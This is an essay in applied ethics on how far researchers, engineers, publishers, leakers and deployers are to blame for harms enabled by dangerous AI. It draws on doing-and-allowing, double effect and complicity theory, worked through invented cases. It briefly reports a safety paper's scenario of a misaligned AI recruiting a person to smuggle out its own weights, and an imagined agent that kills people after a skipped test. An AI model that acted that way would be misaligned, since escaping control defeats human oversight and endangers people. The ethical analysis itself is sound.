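# Moral responsibility for helping to release or enable a dangerous AI system

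## What counts as helping a dangerous AI system into the world?

People who help to build, release or spread a dangerous AI system may contribute to a harm that somebody or something else brings about. Their moral responsibility is a problem in applied ethics that draws on older arguments about accomplices, negligence and excuses. Suppose a laboratory publishes a model and a stranger uses it to make a weapon that kills people. The stranger is a murderer on any account, but it is much less clear how to judge the head of the laboratory, the engineers who trained the model, the investors who paid for it and the firm that sold the chips.

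Here, a helper is anyone whose act or omission makes it easier for a dangerous AI system to exist or spread, or for someone to use it, but who does not do the harm themselves. The principal is the person who commits the wrong. Complicity is responsibility for contributing to someone else's wrong, and philosophers disagree about what it requires. A helper can be a company as well as a person. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) treats institutions as capable of moral responsibility, though ultimately only because their individual members are.

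The systems at issue are mostly general-purpose AI, which can do many kinds of task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, stresses that the useful abilities and the harmful ones are often the same. For example, a system that writes working code can also help to write malware. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. Here, "dangerous" means only that someone's use of the system, or its own behaviour, could do grave harm. Most uses of such a system may be harmless or good, which is partly why it is hard to judge the people who helped release or enable it.

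### The roles

Developing a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, by the same report's estimate, and takes specialised labour, very large datasets and a great deal of computing power, so nobody does it alone.

- Researchers work out the methods. They may be a long way from any particular product and still have a part in nearly all of them, since most leading models use one network design, the transformer.
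- Engineers gather the data, write the code, run the training and then adjust the trained model. Since early 2025 more of the gains have come from that last stage, so an engineer who joins late can still add a good deal to what a model can do.
- Executives decide what to build, which tests to require and when to release. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, documents that describe how they plan to manage risk as their models improve. Most of this is still voluntary, and competition pushes executives towards speed.
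- Investors supply the money, and sometimes have a say in how the company spends it.
- Chip makers and cloud companies supply computing power, both for training and for every later use. A cloud company can cut off a customer. A chip maker has less leverage once it has delivered the chips.
- Publishers of open weights put a model's trained parameters online, where anyone can run and alter them.
- A leaker gets the parameters out without the owner's permission, to the public or to a single buyer.
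- Safety staff test the model, build safeguards and advise on whether it is fit for release.

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone who has them and the necessary hardware can run the model without asking permission. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers cannot recall published weights, users can remove the safeguards more easily, and use may go unmonitored. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes open release as lacking an "undo button", but acknowledges that widespread catastrophic misuse of such models has not yet occurred. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), open-weight models trail the best closed ones by an estimated 3 to 12 months, so a developer that publishes weights may be permanently releasing a model close to the best available. The paper also reports that open-weight models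 play a part in many incidents of misuse, though we can't tell from this how many would have happened anyway with a closed model.

Safety staff can also count as helpers. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's approach to safety work. Testers give the model tasks that stand in for the abilities a malicious user would need. If the model does badly, the company can argue that it needs no special safeguards. If it does well, the company adds safeguards and a "red team" tries to break them. The results go into a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe. A company that uses a safety case relies on the people who wrote it, so a tester who signs a weak one makes the release easier.

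### Misuse, and harm by the system itself

Blame depends greatly on whether a person misuses the system or the system itself does harm that nobody wanted. Shah and colleagues say misuse occurs when a user intentionally instructs the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent, as when a hacker gets help with an attack on critical infrastructure. Misalignment occurs when the system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend, though they acknowledge that they read "knowingly" very broadly. They treat mistakes as a separate category. For example, an agent that runs a power grid might cause an outage by overloading a line because it had no information that the line needed maintenance.

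Safeguard designers have good reason to distinguish misalignment from mistakes. The distinction matters less for blame, since no human chose the harm in either case, and "harm by the system itself" covers both here. Some harm fits neither category because it results from interactions among many people, firms and systems, with no single one at fault.

When someone misuses an AI system to kill people, the helper can point to that person, the principal, whose free choice came between the helper's act and the deaths. When the system itself does the harm, the helper can point to such an agent only if the AI counts as one. Porter and colleagues say it does not, because an AI system cannot choose to act otherwise than it does; other philosophers appeal to its lack of consciousness or understanding. If they are right, either human beings and their institutions are to blame or no one is. Philosophers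 call a case where no one seems to be to blame a responsibility gap.

Real events could mix the two structures. Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to smuggle out its weights. Work to reduce one danger can also increase the other. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques, which aim to get a system to act on the goals people give it, plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. A system that reliably does as its user asks is more useful to a user with terrible aims. They think some approaches could in principle avoid this trade-off. When an approach does not, an engineer who uses it to make a model more obedient reduces her part in disasters caused by misalignment but increases her part in those caused by misuse.

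### Senses of "responsible"

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used a story about a drunken sea captain to show how many things "responsible" can mean, and Deborah G. Johnson's encyclopedia entry *Responsibility* reproduces it. The captain was responsible for the safety of his passengers because that was his job. He got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship, meaning that he caused it. He maintained that the winter storms were responsible, which uses the word in the same causal sense, although a storm can't be blamed. The doctors thought him responsible for his actions, meaning sane. The courts held him legally responsible for the loss of life and property, and he was morally responsible for the deaths.

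The captain is responsible in every sense of the word, but people who help an AI system often are not, so we should consider each sense separately.

Causal responsibility is the easiest kind to have. Porter and colleagues require only that a person be a cause of the outcome, and they suggest testing whether she was a necessary element of a sufficient set. She passes if some set of actual conditions guaranteed the outcome but would not have guaranteed it without her contribution. Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, discusses a case that shows why it is not enough to ask whether the outcome would have happened without her. Two snipers shoot the same victim in the heart at the same instant. Each shot is enough to kill him, so he would have died even if one sniper had held fire, but both snipers pass the test and are causes of his death. Beckers prefers a modified, counterfactual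 version of the test. On any test this permissive, a model that took 1,000 people to build can have a very large number of human causes, most of whom may have done nothing wrong.

Role responsibility consists of the duties that come with a position. A tester has a duty to report what she finds, and an executive has a duty to read the report. Porter and colleagues add that a role can be badly designed, and that a company should not, for example, give an engineer a deadline she can meet only by neglecting her duty to make the product acceptably safe.

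Legal liability is exposure to punishment or to an order to pay compensation. Liability and blame often overlap, but a person can have one without the other. Duff's *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009) gives examples from English law. If I break your vase through carelessness, I am to blame, but I have not committed criminal damage, which requires intention or awareness of the risk. Conversely, a drunk man whom police officers carry into the street is guilty of being "found drunk in any highway", even though he did not go there by any act of his own.

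Liability can also fall on only one of the many people involved. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and was the only one held criminally liable. Prosecutors did not charge Uber's self-driving unit, despite well-documented engineering failures. Porter and colleagues agree that the driver was negligent, but they object that a conviction like hers can obscure the responsibility of people further up the chain, who may deserve as much blame or more.

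### Control and knowledge

Most philosophers think a person who causes a harm is morally responsible for it only if they also had control and knowledge. In an example from Duff, I knock over your Ming vase while walking down your hall. If a child ran into me so hard that I stumbled, I lacked control. If someone had just put the vase behind the door I was opening, I did not know it was there and nobody could have expected me to. In both cases I broke the vase but am not to blame.

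Knowledge is the more complicated of the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) discusses a case in which John presses a button on a gym wall and starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she falls and breaks her arm. To be blameworthy, John plausibly has to be aware of what he is doing, whatever makes it wrong, what may follow from it, and some alternative open to him. Philosophers dispute each of these requirements. On consequences, some hold that he must have foreseen the kind of injury that occurred, while others think it is enough that he foresaw someone getting hurt. This dispute matters for AI because a developer may expect somebody to do harm with a model but have no idea who or how.

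### Wrongness and blame, justification and excuse

John's act was wrong because it injured Mary for no good reason. But if he thought the button was a light switch, he may not be blameworthy. Blameworthiness is a judgment about the person for doing the act, rather than about the act itself. His ignorance excuses him only if he wasn't at fault for it. If he worked at the gym and had thrown away the instruction booklet unread, or had walked past a sign explaining the button, most philosophers would hold him at least partly to blame. Some also think a person can be blameworthy without acting wrongly, if they do something harmless that they believe is wrong. An example is a man who sells what he believes are stolen AI model weights but hands over a corrupted file.

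Suppose I have driven into your parked car. Duff points out that you would not blame me at once, but you would expect an answer, and two sorts of answer could clear me. I could offer a justification by saying that I swerved because a small boy had run into the road, so hitting the car was the right thing to do in the circumstances. Or I could offer an excuse by saying that the steering suddenly failed although I look after my car conscientiously, so I was not at fault even though there was no good reason to hit your car. Swerving to avoid a snail would not justify the damage, and the steering failure would not excuse me if I never had the steering checked.

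People defending a release can easily confuse justifications with excuses. A developer who says that open weights did more good than harm, for instance by giving researchers with small budgets a model they could not have built, is offering a justification. A developer who says that nobody could have foreseen the attack is offering an excuse, which evidence about the benefits does not support. Both developers still have to answer for what they did. On Duff's account, someone who offers either one accepts that the thing was their doing and denies only that they deserve blame for it.

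### Four cases

It helps to have some fixed examples. These are invented.

The Publisher heads a laboratory and releases a model with open weights. A stranger uses the weights to make a pathogen that kills 10,000 people. The Publisher controlled the release, and deciding whether to release the model was part of the Publisher's job. The case doesn't specify how much the Publisher could foresee or what good the release did for everyone else.

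The Engineer is one of the 1,000 people who built that model. She controlled her own work but not the decision to publish the model. If she is a cause of the deaths at all, she is one of a great many.

The Seller copies out a model's weights for money without asking what the buyer wants them for. He does not know the buyer's plans, just as John did not know about the button, but the Seller is aware that he has not asked about them.

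The Deployer skips a safety test and releases an agent, a system that carries out tasks with little human supervision. The agent causes as many deaths as in the Publisher's case, but nobody misuses it, so no stranger shares the blame. The Deployer did not know this would happen but had passed up a chance to find out.

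## Is enabling harm morally different from doing it?

A stranger made the pathogen, and the laboratory only made that possible. Most people think drowning someone is worse than failing to save them from drowning, so it would help the Publisher's case if releasing a dangerous model were more like failing to rescue someone. But the Publisher acted by releasing the model, and moral philosophers disagree about how to classify people whose actions contribute to a harm that someone else directly causes.

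### Doing and allowing

The British philosopher Philippa Foot, in *Killing and Letting Die*, explained the distinction between the two with a pair of rescue stories. In one, you are driving a jeep to save five people from the tide when you hear that a man elsewhere also needs rescuing. You don't have time for both, so you may leave him to die. In the other, the man is trapped on the road ahead and you can reach the five only by driving over him, which you may not do. In both stories, one person dies and five live if you drive on.

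Foot's explanation depends on how the man comes to die. Whoever starts a fatal sequence of events, or keeps it going when it would have stopped, is the agent of the death, while someone who could stop it and doesn't has only allowed the death. She connects this to rights. It usually takes more to justify interfering with a person than to justify withholding help from him, and driving over the man interferes with him. In her view, it doesn't matter that nobody wants the death. It would be wrong to knowingly expose one person to deadly fumes while making a substance that would save many, even though the poisoning would be a side effect. This example poses a problem for a laboratory that would justify endangering people by the diseases it expects its model to cure.

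Warren Quinn used a different test, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*. He asked whether the agent's most direct contribution to the harm is an action or a failure to act, counting the action of an object as well as the agent's own. Suppose you are on a train, on your way to save some drowning people, and you see a man tied to the rails. You could stop the train, but you let it run on because it is taking you to them. Quinn thought you kill the man even though you only sat there. If you had some other reason for not stopping the train, and would not have minded someone else stopping it, you would only have let him die.

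Quinn also tried to explain why rights against harm should be the stronger ones. He argued that if others could kill me whenever they stood to gain more than I stood to lose, I would have no real say over my body, and it would in effect belong to the community. Frances Howard-Snyder objected that this defence doesn't show why rights against harm in particular should be stronger. By the same reasoning, she argued, we could divide rights into those over the upper half of the body and those over the lower half, and favour one set.

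Fiona Woollard tried to fill that gap. On her account, I do harm if an unbroken sequence of "substantial" facts runs from my behaviour to an unwanted effect on what belongs to someone else. A fact is substantial if it is positive, such as the fact that I pushed a boulder, or if it goes against what we normally presuppose. I merely allow harm if my only connection to it is a non-substantial fact about my own body or belongings, such as the fact that I did not park my car in the boulder's path. She draws the line there because my body would not really be mine if others could damage it at will, or if I had to put it at the service of anyone who needed it. So I need both protection from harm and permission to allow some harm. *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm* (2015), a review of her book, objects that the account seems unable to handle some clear cases of doing harm.

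### Removing a barrier

In this literature, "enabling" harm usually means removing something that was holding the harm back. Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, gave the example of removing a plug, which allows water to flow, and classed enabling as one of two kinds of allowing.

Some cases fit that classification badly. A person leaps from a burning building towards a net that a firefighter has set up, and his enemy pulls the net away. That looks like killing. On the other hand, a doctor who has just connected a patient to a respirator may unplug him so that it can save five new arrivals. That looks like letting him die. Both the enemy and the doctor act, and both take away what was keeping someone alive. Philosophers have proposed several tests for such cases, most of which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy covers:

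- Foot asks whether a harmful sequence was already under way and the agent only removed what would have stopped it. If so, the agent allowed the harm. Samuel Rickless defends this classification for all such cases. He thinks the enemy's malice misleads us, since a passer-by who moved the net to catch five other people would only be letting the first one die.
- Quinn and Jonathan Bennett ask whether the harm came about because of something the agent did. Pulling away a net and unplugging a respirator are both actions, so they count as doing harm.
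- Jeff McMahan divides the cases. Removing a barrier is merely allowing harm if and only if the agent provided the barrier and it either needed more from her to keep working or had not yet begun to work. The enemy did not provide the net, so he did harm.
- Matthew Hanser recognises a separate category, preventing people from being saved. It has the same moral weight as allowing harm if other things are equal, but it is worse if the resources the victim needs do not belong to the agent.
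- Frances Kamm looks for two features that can make letting die easier to justify than killing. The victim loses only life that he would have had with the agent's help at that time, and the alternative is to interfere with the agent. A killing with both features is morally equal to letting die, so her verdict on enabling depends on whether the victim was relying on the agent.
- Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland ask whether the agent is relevant to the harm through something she did, and whether a complete causal process links that action to the harm. If both answers are yes, she did the harm. If both are no, she allowed it. If she acted but no complete process links her to the harm, she enabled it, and they place this morally between doing and allowing.

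A cart on a hill illustrates the last test. If Sue pushes the cart and it hits Bill, a complete process runs from her to his injury. If the cart is already rolling and she removes a rock that would have stopped it, no such process runs from her through the cart to Bill.

Most of the difficulty is over whether it matters who owns the barrier that someone removes. Woollard (2019), in *Barry and Øverland on doing, allowing, and enabling harm*, imagines a boulder rolling towards Victor, and a car that would stop it. Bob drives the car away and Victor dies. Woollard says Bob does harm if the car was Victor's and merely allows harm if it was his own, so if a snake has bitten Bob and he must drive to hospital at once, he may take his own car but not Victor's. Barry (2019), in *Harm, responsibility, and enforceability*, agrees that taking Victor's car is worse, but he calls both cases enabling. He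 wants to draw the distinction before making any moral judgments, because a distinction that already includes property rights will unsurprisingly turn out to matter morally. Bennett made a similar complaint in his Tanner Lectures on Human Values. Whether I "killed" a houseplant by not watering it depends largely on whether watering it was my job, and he wanted to keep considerations like that out of the distinction.

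Barry places enabling nearer to doing mainly because the enabler "gives rise to cost", meaning that the victim would have been fine if the enabler had not been on the scene, which is not true of a bystander. This is a good argument, but the test's result depends on what else we imagine to be absent. If Bob had never come to the hillside, his car would not have been there either, and the boulder would have hit Victor anyway. *Are Enabling and Allowing Harm Morally Equivalent?* (2015) offers a different reason for thinking that enabling is harder to justify than allowing. People sometimes act on a reasonable belief that an obstacle to harm will stay in place, and someone who removes it takes away what they were relying on.

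In *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm*, Barry, Lindauer and Øverland found that when people decide who owes compensation, they treat enabling more like doing if the enabler is culpable and more like allowing if the enabler is innocent. People seem to judge blame, at least partly, before they decide how to treat enabling. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to work out a helper's blame by first deciding whether she did or enabled the harm.

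### Supplying the means

In ordinary speech, "enabling" harm covers more than removing a barrier to it. We say that an arms dealer enabled a massacre even if he only supplied the guns. The philosophers also use the word broadly. One of Foot's examples of enabling is giving someone money so that he can get back on his feet. Barry counts arms sales to a dictatorial regime as enabling, and thinks that knowingly providing the means of harm is a particularly problematic way of contributing to it. Here, we call supplying means, knowledge or help "facilitating" harm, to distinguish it from removing a barrier.

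The difference matters because the case for leniency towards enablers assumes that the threat was already under way. The doctor who withdraws the respirator can say that the disease killed the patient. An arms dealer can only point to the regime's free choice to shoot, since the regime could not have shot those people without guns.

Whether the Publisher removed a barrier to harm depends on when the stranger formed his plan. If he already wanted to make the pathogen and lacked only the knowledge, his ignorance was holding the harm back. The release removed that barrier, so by Foot's test the Publisher allowed the harm. If the idea occurred to him only after he had downloaded the model, no harmful sequence was under way before the release. Rickless says that a hangman who opens the trapdoor does harm, because nothing threatened the prisoner until then, so the Publisher could not use Rickless's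 argument to claim merely to have allowed the deaths. It would be odd if the Publisher's responsibility depended much on this timing, which the Publisher had no way of knowing.

The laboratory's safeguards are another possible barrier, and publishing the weights weakens them. The laboratory provided those safeguards and has to keep them running, so on McMahan's test it merely allows harm by withdrawing them. This seems too lenient, because the laboratory built the system that the safeguards protect people from, whereas McMahan's firefighter did not light the fire. On Woollard's account, it would also matter whether the public had a claim on the safeguards that did not rest only on need. Her usual example is ownership, but a public promise to keep the safeguards in place might also give people such a claim, and breaking it would then bring the release closer to doing harm.

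Kamm's test counts more clearly against the Publisher, because the 10,000 people who died lost lives that had not depended on the Publisher's help. On Barry's test, too, the Publisher gives rise to cost, at least if no other laboratory would have released a similar model. The release is therefore hard to classify as merely allowing harm, although the stranger's choice still distinguishes it from an ordinary killing. Whether that choice reduces the Publisher's responsibility is a question about complicity. Some accounts of complicity don't depend on causation. Pauer-Studer's *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* describes Christopher Kutz's view that an engineer can be accountable for land mines built with his control modules because he participates in the company's work.

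The Deployer's case looks much more like doing harm. By Foot's test, the Deployer started the fatal sequence, and no stranger's choice came in between. The case also closely resembles Quinn's train, since the AI agent was doing the Deployer's work when it killed people. Skipping a test is an omission, and it explains why nobody noticed the danger, but the Deployer also set running the system that killed people.

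Barry and Øverland's test is harder to apply to the Deployer because they explain a complete causal process in terms of transferred or released energy. Woollard points out that a bank transfer or a new law can also be part of an intact sequence, and that energy doesn't describe these cases well. The same problem arises with software. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she has argued elsewhere that how we apply the distinction to designers and users of machines depends partly on norms and conventions we have yet to establish.

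A helper may also learn of the danger after release but before anyone dies. A woman who poisoned a teapot this morning, for example, may still be able to warn the man who will drink from it. If she must choose between warning him and saving five other people from drowning, it seems she must warn him, although someone who had endangered nobody should normally save the five. Yet she may not drive over an unconscious person to give the warning, even if five people are about to drink the tea. Jason Hanna infers from these cases that letting one's own past act kill someone is morally equivalent neither to killing nor to ordinary cases of allowing a death. If that is right, the Deployer has an especially strong duty to switch off the agent. The Publisher can't recall the weights, so the corresponding duty is to warn people and help them prepare.

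### Intending and foreseeing

The Publisher may reply that nobody at the laboratory wanted anyone to die. This appeals to the doctrine of double effect, which Catholic moralists have long used. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* defines it as the view that we may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of achieving a good, even though we may not cause that harm as a means to the same good. People intend their ends and means, but merely foresee the side effects.

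The good must also be great enough to justify the harm. *The Doctrine of Double Effect* gives the example of a doctor who removes a pregnant woman's cancerous uterus, foreseeing that the fetus will die. The death is not his means of saving her, but he still has to show that saving her outweighs it.

Foot tests the doctrine of double effect on merchants who sell cooking oil they know to be poisonous, wanting only the money. She compares them with unemployed gravediggers who pass on the same oil to create work for themselves. The gravediggers intend the deaths and the merchants do not, but she regards both as murderers and says that defenders of the doctrine can agree. Earning a living is not important enough to justify killing innocent people, whether one intends the deaths or only foresees them.

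A helper who intends only profit therefore has a weak defense if he expects deaths. He meets the condition about intention, as does nearly everyone who helps to build or release an AI system, but that doesn't help him unless he also meets the condition about proportion. A helper who intends scientific or medical progress has a better defense because that end is worth more. He may also point out that the merchants knew the oil was poison, whereas he expects almost all users to use the system harmlessly. But then his defense depends mainly on the size of the risk and of the benefit, and little on his good intentions.

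Critics of double effect often raise the problem of closeness. If a fat man blocks the mouth of a cave, the people trapped behind him could claim that they intend only to blow him out of the way and merely foresee his death. Nobody should accept this claim, but it is hard to say in general which effects are too close to the means to count as side effects. Defenders can reply that many cases are still clear, including the helper's, since a laboratory doesn't need anyone to die for its product to succeed.

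Foot's own objection is more damaging to a helper's defence. She came to think that the distinction between doing and allowing explains most of the cases better. Her example of the deadly fumes supports this, since nobody aims at the death but making the gas is still wrong. A defender of double effect could answer that the doctrine never permitted every unintended harm. Foot also grants that intention sometimes matters in its own right, for example when someone lets a beggar die in order to use his body for medicine. So a helper who wanted the deaths would be worse than one who did not, but not wanting them does little to clear anyone of blame.

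### If only outcomes count

Act consequentialists hold that the right act is the one with the best outcome, and they deny that it matters in itself whether we do harm or allow it. James Rachels gave the best-known argument for the second claim. In his example, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones goes to drown his own cousin but finds the boy already unconscious under the water, and leaves him there. Rachels thinks Jones is just as bad as Smith, and concludes that killing is no worse in itself than letting die.

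This view is harsh on helpers in one respect and lenient in another. The deaths count fully against the Publisher's decision, even though someone else released the pathogen. But every benefit of the model also counts in full, so releasing the model was right if it did more good than any alternative, even if it was certain to lead to deaths.

Bennett offers an explanation of why killing normally seems worse. Roughly, he counts me as positively relevant to a death if most of the ways I could have behaved would not have led to it. Such deaths are usually easy to avoid, which makes causing them worse. This explanation doesn't help the Publisher, since nearly everything else the Publisher could have done that day would have kept the weights off the internet. But Quinn found a flaw in Bennett's test. Suppose any movement by Henry will set off a bomb. Most of the ways he could behave then lead to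 a death, so if he waves an arm and sets off the bomb, Bennett has to class that with letting someone die.

The main objection to act consequentialism is that it permits too much. A surgeon who cut up one patient for organs that would save five would produce the better outcome, but almost nobody thinks the surgeon may do it. Bernard Williams's example of George, a chemist under pressure to take a weapons job, raises a related worry about how following the theory would affect people's integrity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Samuel Scheffler argues that we could not treat each other as responsible agents without giving special importance to what people do, as opposed to what they allow.

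Consequentialists reply that these intuitions are unreliable. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose a treatment plan for a disease that would kill 600. When one plan was described as certain to save 200 people, 72% chose it over a gamble. Only 22% chose the same plan when it was described as one in which 400 would die. Perhaps killing seems worse than letting die because killing looks like a loss and a failed rescue looks like a missed gain. Kamm answers with the case of a driver who is taking five healthy people to get anti-venom before poisonous snakes reach their town. She argues that it would be wrong for him to run over a healthy person in the road to get there in time, even though death would be a loss for all six. So the loss effect can't be the whole explanation.

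*Shouldn't it matter to the victim?* suggests a more general doubt, that as the tests for doing and allowing get more complicated, it becomes harder to believe that they mark a deep division in nature, although how much that should matter morally is a further question. The long list of tests for removing a barrier gives this doubt some support. The doubt is weaker against the basic contrast between driving over a man and failing to reach him, which almost everyone can draw without a theory.

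### Rules, respect, agreement and character

Other theories leave more room for the distinction but handle helpers in different ways.

Rule consequentialists ask which rules would have the best consequences if people generally accepted them. A rule against killing is easy to learn and usually easy to follow, whereas a rule that required us to prevent every harm would exhaust us, so they have practical reasons to distinguish doing harm from failing to prevent it. Similar reasoning supports a strict rule about releasing dangerous models, because the people who decide often stand to profit and nobody can undo the release if they misjudge the risk. J. J. C. Smart objected that if we follow a rule for its good consequences, keeping to it when we can see that breaking it would do more good is mere "rule worship". The usual reply is that people who feel free to make exceptions will make too many,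 and that a good code can include an exception for preventing disaster. This exception is likely to cause arguments about AI, since a laboratory may claim that it is releasing a model to prevent something worse.

Kantians ask whether everyone could act on the helper's principle, and whether she treats other people as ends and never merely as means. The Publisher does not use the victims as means, but it is hard to see how they could have agreed to a policy of giving such a tool to anyone who wants it. Kant reached a notorious verdict on one helper in a 1797 essay, where a murderer asks a man where his intended victim is. Kant said that the man must not lie, and that if his honest answer leads to the victim's death, the harm is an accident and not his doing. A theory that clears this man will clear almost any helper, but many later Kantians think Kant misapplied his own principles. Christine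 Korsgaard argues that a policy of lying to murderers who conceal their purpose passes the test of universal law, and respect for the victim seems to count just as strongly against giving the murderer a weapon. The Deployer gets no special treatment for having used a machine because, as Kamm points out, machines can also violate a victim's moral status.

Contractualists such as T. M. Scanlon hold that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. They compare individuals' objections one at a time. Someone who will die because of a release can object to it much more strongly than someone who would lose a useful program can object to a ban. But nobody knows beforehand who will die. If 10,000 deaths fall at random on a world population of about eight billion, each person's risk is one in 800,000, which many might accept in return for a good tool. So if contractualists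 consider only each person's risk in advance, they could permit a release that is certain to kill 10,000 people. They can reply that the objections of those who actually die should count at full strength, but then they have to explain why we may build roads and bridges, which are also nearly certain to kill someone.

Virtue ethicists ask what an act shows about the person's character. Foot, for example, says that refusing to rescue a stranger can show a gross lack of charity even when the stranger has no right to our help. A publisher who never asks what strangers might do with a model could likewise be callous or reckless, whether or not releasing it counts as doing harm. Critics object that publishers can't use such judgments to decide which models to release. Virtue ethicists reply that the judgments do guide action, because people who want to avoid being callous or reckless know they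 have to look into the risks. Being vague about which releases are permissible is also a less serious fault when the question is how much blame someone deserves.

### When the harm is mass death

A distinction between doing and enabling harm that works when one death is weighed against five may not work when millions of people could die. This depends partly on what the helper would have to give up. Barry and Øverland think that a person must give up more to avoid doing harm than to avoid enabling it, and more to avoid enabling it than to avoid allowing it. When one life is at stake, these differences can decide whether an act is permissible. Barry thinks, for example, that a bystander need not give up his life savings to save one child. But if delaying a product for a month would save 10,000 people, that sacrifice is too small to excuse even someone who merely allowed the deaths, so the release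 is impermissible whether we call it doing, enabling or allowing harm.

The distinction can still matter when the release would also save lives. Suppose the release carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of 10,000 deaths, an expected loss of ten lives, and would save 15 lives through better medicine. An act consequentialist would approve. Suppose someone else thinks that doing harm is justified only if it saves two lives for each life lost, while enabling harm requires only 1.2. (These ratios are invented, and no philosopher discussed here defends them.) On this view, saving 15 lives is enough to justify the release if it counts as enabling harm, which requires 12, but not if it counts as doing harm, which requires 20.

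A constraint based on ratios gives the same answers if we multiply all the numbers by 1,000, so it matters equally at any scale. A constraint that required a fixed number of extra lives saved would matter less as the numbers grew. If that number were six, the constraint would forbid the small release, which saves only five more lives than are lost, but it would hardly matter when the expected loss was 10,000 and the gain 15,000. Some philosophers hold instead that the constraint against doing harm applies only up to a threshold, beyond which enough lives are at stake to justify the harm. Foot mentions a stricter possibility, that nothing could justify deliberately killing the innocent, but that rule would not apply to a helper who does not intend the deaths.

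Kamm gives a reason for thinking that some difference between doing and allowing harm remains. If a runaway trolley is heading for five people and a bystander could turn it onto five others, the bystander must not turn it. If doing and allowing were equally easy to justify, it would not matter which five died. It is hard to see why the answer would change with 10,000 people on each track. But when a catastrophe could kill nearly everyone, there may be no comparable benefit to weigh against it, because the people who would have benefited would be dead too.

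Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill object to the claim that doing harm is much harder to justify than allowing it. Almost everything we do will cause some unforeseeable harm in the distant future, so if the claim is true, it seems we should all do as little as possible. Charlotte Unruh replies that doing harm is harder to justify only when our behaviour, judged beforehand, increases somebody's risk of harm. A person who drives to the shops can rely on this reply if the trip leaves everyone's prospects as good as before. But a laboratory can't rely on it to justify releasing a model if it has evidence that the model could help someone make a pathogen, because the release makes a great many people's prospects worse.

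Finally, a kind of act that is easier to justify is not always less blameworthy when it is unjustified. Quinn gives the example of entering someone's home without permission. The police need less justification for this than an ordinary citizen does, but an unjustified break-in by the police is, if anything, worse. He thought blame for violating a right depends much more on motive and expected harm than on how easily other considerations can override the right. On that view, a Publisher who expected thousands of deaths and released the model anyway, without a good enough reason, could deserve more blame than the Deployer, even though the Deployer did the harm and the Publisher only enabled it.

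## When is a helper complicit in another person's wrong?

The stranger who made the pathogen, and nobody at the laboratory, chose to kill people. If the Publisher is to blame for the deaths as well as for a careless release, something has to connect the Publisher to the stranger's crime. Criminal lawyers have long described such connections. English and American courts treat an accomplice to a crime as if he had committed it himself.

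Kutz (2007) points out in *Causeless complicity* that the class of accomplices could be enormous. The person who commits the crime has to do something fairly specific, such as burning down a house, but almost anything that one person says or does might help or encourage another. Courts narrow the class partly by considering the accomplice's state of mind. In Britain he need only have known that his act would tend to help the crime, while the usual American rule requires that he meant to help.

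Philosophers also disagree about what an accomplice must know or intend, and about whether he must make a difference to what happens. Christopher Kutz, an American legal philosopher, thinks an accomplice must intend to take part but need not make a difference. John Gardner, a former Professor of Jurisprudence at Oxford, thought an accomplice must make a difference, though he makes it through the principal, the person who commits the wrong. Chiara Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin think knowingly contributing to the wrong is enough.

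### Taking part

Kutz's main example is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, which killed tens of thousands of people. About 8,000 airmen took part. Kutz thinks the raids were inhumane and had no military value, although the second point is controversial. Each airman's share of the destruction was tiny, and the city would have burned even if he had stayed at home. If people are accountable only for the difference they make, none of the airmen is accountable for the firestorm.

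Kutz avoids this result with his Complicity Principle, which Pauer-Studer quotes. Under its first clause, on the basis of accountability, I am accountable for what other people do if I intentionally take part in their wrong or in the harm they cause. Under the second, on the object of accountability, I am accountable for everything we do together, "independently of the actual difference I make".

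For Kutz, you take part in what a group is doing when you act with the intention of doing your share of it. If you buy cheese for our picnic and I buy wine, neither of us has produced a picnic, but each purchase makes sense only as part of one, and both of us can say "we had a picnic". Kutz thinks each of the airmen can likewise say "we burned Dresden", even though none of them can say "I burned Dresden".

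Accountability in this sense is only a threshold. Kutz (2000), in *Complicitous Accountability*, a chapter of his book on complicity, says that the right response to a participant depends on her relationship to the victims and to the people judging her. He also sees a moral difference between doing wrong directly and taking part in it. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, a commentary on the Dresden case, suggests that nobody should accuse an airman who took part of homicide, but that he owes regret, remembrance and perhaps some active support for peace with Germany. There would be something wrong with him if he said he didn't care what happened because his own bombs had not changed the number of dead.

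The Complicity Principle applies quite well to the Engineer. She is one of 1,000 people, and the laboratory might well have finished the model without her, but she meant to do her part in building it. If publishing the weights was wrong, Kutz can hold her accountable for that even though the decision wasn't hers. She might object that she only cleaned training data and had no view about the release. Kutz considers a similar excuse from Miriam, a pacifist who says she only works in a university laboratory. The US Defense Department pays for her research and is likely to use it in weapons. Kutz answers that we can't make sense of her work without mentioning the larger project, and that the best explanation of her disclaimer is that she has already noticed her own involvement.

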